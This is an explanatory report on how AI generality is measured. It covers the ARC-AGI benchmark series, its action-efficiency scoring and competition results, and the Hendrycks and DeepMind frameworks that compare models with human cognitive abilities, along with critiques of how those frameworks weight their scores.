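The simplest way to compare systems is to give them all the same test. By 2016, companies and universities had begun releasing platforms on which anyone could train and test an agent. These seemed likely to make comparison much easier, but none became a common measure of generality. The ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet started in 2019 and a non-profit foundation now runs, has come closer. However, AI systems have improved so quickly on each version that the foundation keeps replacing it, and scores on different versions are not comparable.

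### The platforms of 2013 to 2016

| Platform | What an agent could do there |
|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | Play Atari 2600 video games |
| OpenAI Gym | Attempt a varied collection of tasks through one interface, including control problems, simulated robots, board games and the shooting game *Doom* |
| OpenAI Universe | Use almost any computer program as a person would, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse |
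| Malmo (Microsoft) | Navigate, survive and cooperate in worlds that researchers build inside *Minecraft* |
| DeepMind Lab | Explore mazes or play laser tag in three dimensions, from a first-person view |
| CommAI-env (Facebook) | Learn to count, memorise lists and follow directions by exchanging bits with the environment |

Most of these platforms use the same exchange of actions, observations and rewards as Legg and Hutter's environments, so in principle they could include many existing benchmarks. Universe started with 1,000 environments.

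Hernández-Orallo and colleagues thought variety was not enough. They called the platforms' combined contents an "unstructured collection of tasks", because nobody had yet solved the problem of how to choose and weight tasks. An average over Universe's environments, for example, would have depended on how many browser games OpenAI happened to add. The Arcade Learning Environment, by contrast, offered so few games that researchers' methods became too specialised.

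OpenAI dropped Universe in 2018 in favour of Gym Retro, a library of old console games. Malmo became the basis for MineRL, a series of *Minecraft* competitions. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari benchmark. It trained on each game separately, so its scores are weak evidence about how it would handle a new game.

Gym has had the most lasting influence. The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium, and many researchers still use essentially the same interface. The shared interface makes experiments easier to repeat, but each researcher decides which tasks to run and how to combine the scores.

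### Grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Chollet released the first version alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and he wanted its tasks to require very little prior knowledge.

In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, if the largest shape turns red and everything else disappears in every pair, the solver must draw the new grid's largest shape in red on an otherwise empty background. A grid can have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

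*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report on the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, explains how the first version was meant to resist memorisation. Every task was different, so a system could not look up the answer, and each had too few examples for learning methods that need large amounts of data. The tasks relied only on "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

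ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but more complicated rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with about 30 in the first version.

The foundation runs annual competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes the conditions for ARC-AGI-2. Entrants can study 1,000 training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, but the foundation keeps 240 others hidden. Half of these are "semi-private" and determine the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other half determine the final result. Each program has 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to attempt about 340 hidden test grids. In that time, one open model with 27 billion parameters could generate about 62,000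 tokens (pieces of words) per grid, enough for one long attempt at each but not two. The score therefore depends partly on how well a team uses limited hardware.

The foundation describes all the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 as solvable by humans. It required that at least two of the nine or ten people who typically tried each task solve it within two attempts. A typical person may not be able to solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study of the benchmark's first version in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Yet 99% of those tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them.

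### Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation launched a third version made up of turn-based games. Players know at the start which actions are available, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

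The designers excluded anything that would reward cultural knowledge, including letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tested whether each game was new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical use of description length, which Legg and Hutter had used to weight environments.

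The winning program in a 2025 trial contest learned to predict which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58%, largely by trying as many useful-looking actions as possible. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* acknowledged that random search could beat some of the trial games. For the final version, the designers therefore required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on introductory levels, which could be easier.

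The benchmark has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and use different mechanics by design, so practising on the public games should help only a little. The foundation uses half of these 110 to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, and reserves the other half for the competition.

### Scoring by action efficiency

In the first two versions, only the answer matters. In ARC-AGI-3, the score also depends on how many actions the player took. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual interface for such games, gives the formula from the official scoring program:

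S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here S is the score for a completed level, a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the human baseline. The foundation sets h to the median number of actions used by first-time players who completed the level. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. Suppose a system completes the first four levels and gets stuck on the fifth:

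| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/15 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2/15 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.15 | 3/15 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4/15 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5/15 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.397** |

The system scores about 40% on this game. Its score on the third level would have been 1.56, but level scores are capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. A game's score also cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, which here is 10/15, or about 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

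Squaring the ratio penalises wasted actions severely. A system that takes twice as many actions as a human earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. When the foundation tests commercial models, it stops them at five times the human number, at which point completing the level would earn only 4%.

The foundation changed the rule on 14 April 2026, less than a month after the launch. The baseline had been the second-best player on each level, and ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck had affected it too much. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way to judge it, and that choice could prevent them from finishing in the lowest number of actions. The foundation also raised the limit on each level's score from 1 to 1.15, so that a very good player could make up for one poor level. The episode shows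 that the meaning of "human-level" depends on which human the designers choose, although the foundation estimated that scores would rise by only half a percentage point.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty, because this formula counts only actions in the game. Schaul and colleagues had wanted their test to take computing time into account. The foundation does so only indirectly, by limiting contestants' hardware and showing the cost of each commercial model's run beside its score.

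*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that counting actions reveals differences that a pass or fail would hide. But it warns that a system can match people's efficiency without having learned the same concepts or revised the same hypotheses, and that human efficiency is not a standard of good reasoning. These are reasonable limits on what the score can mean, though they would be a stronger objection to the benchmark if the foundation wanted to show that machines think like people, rather than that they learn new games as quickly.

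### What the human baseline leaves out

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It recorded 486 members of the public playing 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game was eligible only if at least two completed every level. The players received the same information as AI systems, and each had a single attempt. This human baseline is unusually careful by the standards of AI research.

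The score is easy to misread, however, because a system that scores 100% has done much better than a randomly chosen person would. In the published results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another.

The LessWrong user momom2 complains in *momom2's shortform* that the metric guarantees high human scores and penalizes anything below them. The metric does largely guarantee high human scores, because people who fail a level have no effect on its baseline, while a system that fails it gets zero. But at launch the best commercial models scored below 1% on the private games, far below what most of the human players achieved on the public ones, so the complaint doesn't show that the low AI scores were an illusion.

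momom2 also argues that the metric is close to binary: a system either matches the best humans or it doesn't. "Best" is too strong for a median player, but later results partly support the rest of the point. The foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported in September 2026 that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules, and that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. For such models, the score mostly depends on whether they work out the game at all.

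It is also unclear whether the games test reasoning, as their designers intended, or perception. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". A person sees a coloured picture, while a language model may receive the same picture as 4,096 numbers, in which a moving object may be much harder to recognise.

### The competition record

| Year | Version | Teams | Winning score |
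|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 across both 2026 contests | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | (included above) | 72.56% |

Scores fell between 2024 and 2025 because the test was harder, not because the systems were worse. The foundation had set a target of 85% for its grand prize, and nobody reached it in either year.

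The results of 4 December 2026 were very different. The journalist Hamza Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second in that contest and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC-AGI-2 is now close to saturation, the point at which leading systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. The grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed, although some commercial models had by then scored close to 100% on its semi-private games under favourable test conditions.

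Commercial models can't take part in the competitions, because entries have to run offline and contestants must publish their code to win a prize, so the winning score doesn't measure the best AI available. When the 2025 contest ended, the winning score was 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task. Systems using commercial models scored higher but cost more. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified on ARC-AGI-2 by then scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and a system that the start-up Poetiq built around another commercial model scored 54% at about $30 per task.

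### How the leading systems work

The 2020 winner tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Most entrants followed this approach for the next three years, and according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) the record on the private tasks stood at 33% before the 2024 contest. That year's breakthrough was test-time training, in which a neural network trains briefly on a task's examples before answering. The 2025 winner, NVIDIA's NVARC team, combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial puzzles.

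Other teams had language models write programs. In Jeremy Berman's system, the model proposes many rules, tests them on the example grids, and revises the most promising. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that one version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

By 2026 this kind of trial and revision had become much more elaborate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the two public leaderboards. For the puzzles, several copies of a language model independently write and test programs, and another copy checks and corrects their answers. For the games, the model tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, so it can continue when its earlier work no longer fits in its memory.

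Much of Frieder's work went into fitting a model with 176 billion parameters onto the contest hardware. He removed some parts of the network, stored others with less numerical precision, and then trained the smaller model to recover lost performance. He concludes that no single component explains the result. An evaluator therefore can't infer the underlying model's ability from the score.

Tufa Labs kept its system simpler. The version that led the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June uses a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026). The model writes a few lines of Python, takes an action, checks the result and tries again. The team found that hand-made tools made the model worse, and attributed its progress to better models and the ability to use images as well as text.

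At the other extreme, some very small systems do surprisingly well. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and isn't trained before it sees a puzzle, yet it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, with about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. OpenAI's GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and answer questions, scored 0% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

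These results make it hard to treat an ARC score as a measure of generality in the sense of breadth, because a program that can only solve grid puzzles ranks above a model that can do many kinds of task. Chollet could answer that he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns, and that CompressARC learns a great deal from a few examples. That is a good defence of the benchmark as a test of efficient learning within one kind of puzzle, but it gives no reason to expect the same system to learn anything else.

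### Why hidden tasks were not enough

A private test stops developers from training on the test itself, but they can still train on millions of similar tasks. The foundation describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. Eventually the model has seen so many kinds of puzzle that few of the hidden ones are new to it. This problem is broader than ordinary contamination because it does not require any test item to leak.

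ARC Prize believes that models have been trained on ARC data, whether or not developers intended it. ARC task files represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is strong evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but much weaker evidence of how much that raised its score, which ARC Prize says it doesn't know.

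Practice probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 24% to 91%. In March 2026 the latest language models did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first, although puzzles of this kind had been public for more than six years. The approaches that worked all let a system adapt to each task, by training on its examples, testing programs or reasoning at length. Tufa Labs' experience also suggests that general improvements in open models helped. But those models may themselves have trained on ARC-like puzzles, so the contest results can't show how much of the rise came from practice and how much from better reasoning.

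The foundation tried to solve this problem in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games unlike the public ones. The winning score of 72.56% came only about eight months after the launch, so this precaution didn't keep the benchmark hard for long. But the precaution makes the result more impressive, because practising on the 25 public games, which were easier and had different mechanics, could hardly have been enough. Developers could still create their own games in the same format, or build in strategies that suit it, such as systematically checking what each key does. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to exclude it from its official leaderboard of commercial models, but it can't inspect what those models were trained on.

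Hidden tasks can therefore show that a system handles new examples of a known format. They show much less about how it would handle an unfamiliar format, which is closer to what people usually want to know about a general-purpose system. The best time to test that is just after a new format appears, before anyone can prepare for it.

### The case for replacing each version

The foundation presents regularly replacing its benchmark as part of the method, because it wants to measure the gap between what people and AI systems can learn, and this gap changes as AI improves. Each version focuses on something that is easy for people but not for current systems. By Chollet's criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

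This criterion doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks, so developers can't meet it by preparing for one. The foundation never treated a high score on a single version as proof of AGI. After GPT-6 Astra scored highly on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also argues that the early versions were useful for a time, because ARC-AGI-1 showed clearly when models that reason before answering could do something their predecessors couldn't.

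But a series that works this way can't provide a common measure over time. Scores of 53.5% on the first version, 24.03% on the second and 72.56% on the third come from different tasks, and the third score also depends on efficiency. Evaluators could partly solve this with item response theory, by giving the same systems tasks from several versions and placing all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. The foundation has instead kept a separate score for each version.

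Choosing tasks that current AI does poorly also makes a low score at launch almost inevitable. The score shows that a gap exists, but not how large it is compared with everything else people can do. People would look equally bad on a benchmark of tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people. If the designers one day fail to find another suitable task, AI may have caught up, or they may only have run out of ideas that fit into a short puzzle or game.

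The next version, ARC-AGI-4, will move further from the original format. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than grids, which are either correct or not, and games, which have a definite end, because judging whether an idea is new and worthwhile usually takes someone who knows the subject.

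## Can tests of human cognition measure machines?

Each version of ARC-AGI shows one gap between people and AI. Two newer programmes try to cover all of human cognition. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published the first in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, who helped organise the 2015 workshop in Austin. Google DeepMind published the second in March 2026. Both divide cognition into ten parts and compare machines with people on each, but they use different parts and compute their results differently.

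### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, to decide what to test.

Psychologists built the model by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will usually do well on another, and will probably do fairly well on puzzles too. Factor analysis, a statistical method, looks for a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that could explain these correlations.

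The CHC model has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow skills, such as remembering which items belong together. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, such as working memory and visual processing. The top layer is a single general factor, g, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. Nearly all major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person have moved towards this model since the late 1990s. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also cite psychologists who challenge it.

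### Ten domains and a total

The battery has ten domains, most of them close to CHC's broad abilities. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | A sample test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
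| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
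| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape can't fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, as tested, it couldn't handle images or sound. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

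These scores date from October 2025. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models in August 2026, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. GPT-5's score can't show whether they are right, because GPT-5 is a much older model.

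The battery is a list of tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators check by hand whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it hard for a developer to train on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. But two careful evaluators could reach different total scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

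Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every area in the battery, and that a college degree isn't enough. One sample question asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which plenty of graduates couldn't give. A typical well-educated adult would therefore probably score below 100%, so a score of 57% doesn't necessarily put a machine just over halfway to an ordinary graduate. Interpreting a machine's score depends heavily on how far below 100% that adult would score.

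They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can appear to remember a project if its user resupplies all the earlier documents each time. This works for a while, but it is inefficient and fails when the task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that often invents facts can use a search tool, which helps with public facts but doesn't give it memories of its own.

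### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's work on this began with "Levels of AGI" (2023), in which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed a scale that rated performance as emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. "Competent" meant at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th. They applied the same levels to narrow and general systems, so a program could be a virtuoso at Go without being even an emerging AGI. They didn't supply the tests needed to place a general system on the scale.

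*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such tests. The team includes Morris and Shane Legg, co-author of the universal intelligence measure. The paper lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, resisting impulses and switching approach). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

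This list comes from psychology and neuroscience more broadly, including brain imaging and studies of patients, and it differs from the CHC-based one in several ways:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A tenth of the total | Measured separately, since it also depends on hardware |
| Mathematics | A tenth of the total | No faculty of its own |
| Learning | Part of long-term memory storage | A faculty |
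| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty |
| Social understanding | Spread across several domains | A faculty |
| Short- and long-term memory | Separate domains | One faculty |

The most important difference concerns memory. Burnell and colleagues think that short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain and may not exist in AI systems. They would measure how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long, regardless of how it does so. In their view, a model that keeps track of a project by rereading its old notes has some memory, and a test should measure how well this works. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same behaviour disguises a lack of memory. Two evaluators could therefore observe the same behaviour and disagree about whether the system has the ability.

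### Three stages of testing

Evaluators would first test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, range from easy to very hard for people, and vary in format so that one odd feature can't distort the result. The tasks should stay private, and an independent third party should check them and the results.

Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They chose adults because many useful abilities develop fully only in adulthood, and set an educational minimum because schooling strengthens those abilities. This standard is more modest than mastery of every domain and much easier to check, because researchers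 can recruit the people it refers to.

Finally, evaluators would work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one faculty, which they regard as a significant weakness. The second is above the median on all ten and would probably do well in many real situations. The third outperforms the whole sample on every faculty, but they would still want further evidence because no sample includes the full range of human ability.

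They identify three main sources of uncertainty in any profile:

- **Task quality.** A badly worded prompt or too narrow a selection of tasks can change the result dramatically.
- **Construct validity.** A test of attention might also require a lot of knowledge, or the system might have seen the answers in training.
- **Randomness.** A generative model can give very different answers to the same question, especially when the task has many steps.

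A system that scores at the 52nd percentile may not be above the median. Evaluators could calculate each percentile from average scores or with item response theory, but either way they would have to report a range.

### What an average conceals

Suppose system A scores at the 95th percentile in nine faculties and the 20th in the tenth, while system B scores at the 60th in all ten.

| System | Nine faculties | Tenth faculty | Average | Above the median in all ten? |
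|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 87.5 | No |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes |

A's average is far higher, but four fifths of the sample would beat it at a faculty that Burnell and colleagues consider necessary for general intelligence. If the tenth faculty is learning, A may be excellent on its first day in a job and no better a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a system could likewise reach 90% on their own total with no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

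A profile also needs careful reading because most people would fail DeepMind's test of scoring above the median in every faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed, only about one person in 11 would pass. A system that barely passes has therefore done something most people can't. A single percentile below 50 can't by itself show that a system is less general than people are, since nearly everyone scores below the median in at least one faculty. The size of the gap and how much the system's work depends on that faculty matter more.

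### The Kaggle hackathon

The paper's profiles are imaginary because the tests needed to produce real ones didn't exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the public announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited people to design those tests. They chose the five faculties with the largest gaps in existing benchmarks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Kaggle accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

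The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. GAUGE, Eros GenAI's test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won a grand prize. Hacker News users complained that another grand-prize winner was obviously AI-generated. An AI-written test could still be good, so the complaint matters mainly if it means the judges didn't check what the entry measured.

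Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the track prizes for executive functions. Its co-designer zxsimon explains in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* that the rules had to be easy so that a player's failures would reflect poor planning or inflexibility rather than trouble understanding the game.

In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need to switch strategy. One Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

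In the Battle Games, each side has three creatures, and the player has to discover which ones do well against which opponents. The model Qwen3-30B found a very good match on its third turn but then retested its other creatures. It settled on a plan around turn 13, just as the game reversed the rules, and then failed to look for a new match.

These failures look much like poor executive function in a person. But other models went wrong at the start of the Farm Games because of basic reasoning errors, so a low score doesn't always mean inflexibility. zxsimon also wonders whether the scores reflect the best the models can do, since a different prompt can change them, and concedes that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work and hasn't proved stable under different prompts.

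Another entry in the same track asked models to schedule employees' shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports that the entry's designer used optimisation software to find the best possible schedule and scored each model from 0 to 100 against it. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on the smallest problems to 28.6 on the largest, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest overall average, but that score alone would not show that it did worst of the top four models on the largest problems.

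Google DeepMind has since launched another Kaggle benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, which deals with randomness in models' answers. It checks whether models can answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly (2026) announced the benchmark, which has 544 prompts, on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The accompanying hackathon offers $50,000 to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail.

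### Human baselines in practice

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own hackathon shows why such comparisons are rare. Turn Bench, a benchmark from the hackathon, has eight games with 100 scenarios each, but its designers tried it on only five people, all of whom found it quite trivial.

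Five people are enough to show that the games aren't absurdly hard, but far too few to estimate a percentile. Even if only 55% of adults found the games easy, all five people in a random group would find them easy about one time in 20. Five people also divide the scale into steps of 20 percentage points, so nobody could tell a system at the 85th percentile from one at the 95th. To place a system at the 99th percentile, evaluators need hundreds of people for each task in every faculty. The shift-scheduling entry avoids the problem by comparing models with the best possible answer, but its scores don't show how people would do.

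A fair comparison also requires the same tools, as well as the same questions. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of historical knowledge. If the system can search the internet, the test no longer measures what it remembers, and its score shouldn't be compared with those of people who had to answer from memory. Burnell and colleagues would let people use the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures searching rather than memory.

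Reading raises a different difficulty because people see or touch text, while language models receive it as tokens. Models don't have to recognise letters on a page, but they may struggle to spell or to notice a small change in a word. Burnell and colleagues settle for requiring that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

### Should every domain count equally?

In *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), the linguist Brett Reynolds objects to giving every domain the same weight. Reynolds imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory storage. Such a system can never build on experience. Equal weighting penalises this weakness only as much as slowness, though a slow system can still learn over time.

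He sees general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster", an idea from the philosophy of biology. Members of a species vary, but they share many features because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those features together. He argues that intelligence likewise consists of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them working when conditions change. For example, someone whose working memory suffers under stress can rely more on what they already know.

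An ability should then count for more if others depend on it. Measuring this directly would involve damaging one ability and seeing which others deteriorate, which nobody can ethically do to people. Reynolds proposes a provisional formula for the weight of domain i:

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

Here g is how strongly the domain correlates with the general factor in people, s is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on the domain, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. Evaluators rescale g and s so that each sums to 1 over the ten domains, then report the range of totals across values of λ. In his made-up example, a system that is strong in reasoning and memory but slow and poor at hearing scores 68% with equal weights and 71–76% with his weights.

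Reynolds also gives an example set of weights, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. We can apply them to the published scores, along with two other changes that someone might reasonably make:

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
| Reynolds's example weights | 30% | 64% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, nine equal domains | 28% | 61% |
| Speed left out, nine equal domains | 27% | 60% |

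His weights raise GPT-5's total, although the model has the weakness he complained about. Long-term storage counts for only 7%, down from 10%, because he relied heavily on human data, in which storage isn't among the abilities most closely tied to the general factor. An otherwise perfect system with no long-term storage would go from 90% to 93%. Modest weights can't make an ability indispensable. That requires a minimum score in each domain, or a rule that multiplies scores instead of adding them, under which both models would get zero.

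GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so the choice of weights doesn't affect which model is ahead. It does affect how close GPT-5 seems to 100%, which is what people usually quote. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth and that other choices could be reasonable. The weights within each domain are less visible but deserve the same scrutiny. For instance, recognising speech is worth four points and planning only one.

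### Testing once or testing again

Reynolds also objects that a system takes each test only once. He imagines a model that scores 70% for reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, and asks which figure belongs in its profile. He would repeat the tests after one day, three days and a week, in new sessions, and measure three kinds of stability on scales from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability** is high when a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern under different conditions.
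- **Durable learning** is the share of newly taught material that the system retains. If it scores 0.8 just after a lesson and then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at the three delays, it has kept 100%, 75% and 50%, so its result is 0.75.
- **Error decay** is how far a system reduces its mistakes over several attempts with feedback, minus a penalty for getting worse along the way.

Reynolds multiplies the three measures and takes the cube root. A system with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.54, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.67, so its poor retention has more effect. Reynolds notes that the first measure stays perfect even if every score falls by half, because the pattern of scores is the same. He therefore also reports the change in the overall level.

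Delays affect machines differently from people, however. A person forgets overnight, but a model whose parameters stay fixed is the same model the next morning. Its reasoning score in a new session should fall only if the first score depended on something the new session lacks, such as earlier conversation, notes or tools. Testers could reveal that dependence without waiting by removing these aids. Reynolds also proposes this, and treats a tool as a genuine extension of an ability if performance declines gently without it.

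Testing whether a system can retain something new requires a delay, and Hendrycks and colleagues already include delayed tests, such as asking about the previous day's conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on them. The criticism that testing is one-off is therefore weaker for the memory domain than for the rest of the battery, where nobody has checked whether the scores hold up when the questions or available tools change. Reynolds's numbers are all illustrations, and applying his measures to real systems would show whether they add much.

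### Do human abilities exist in machines?

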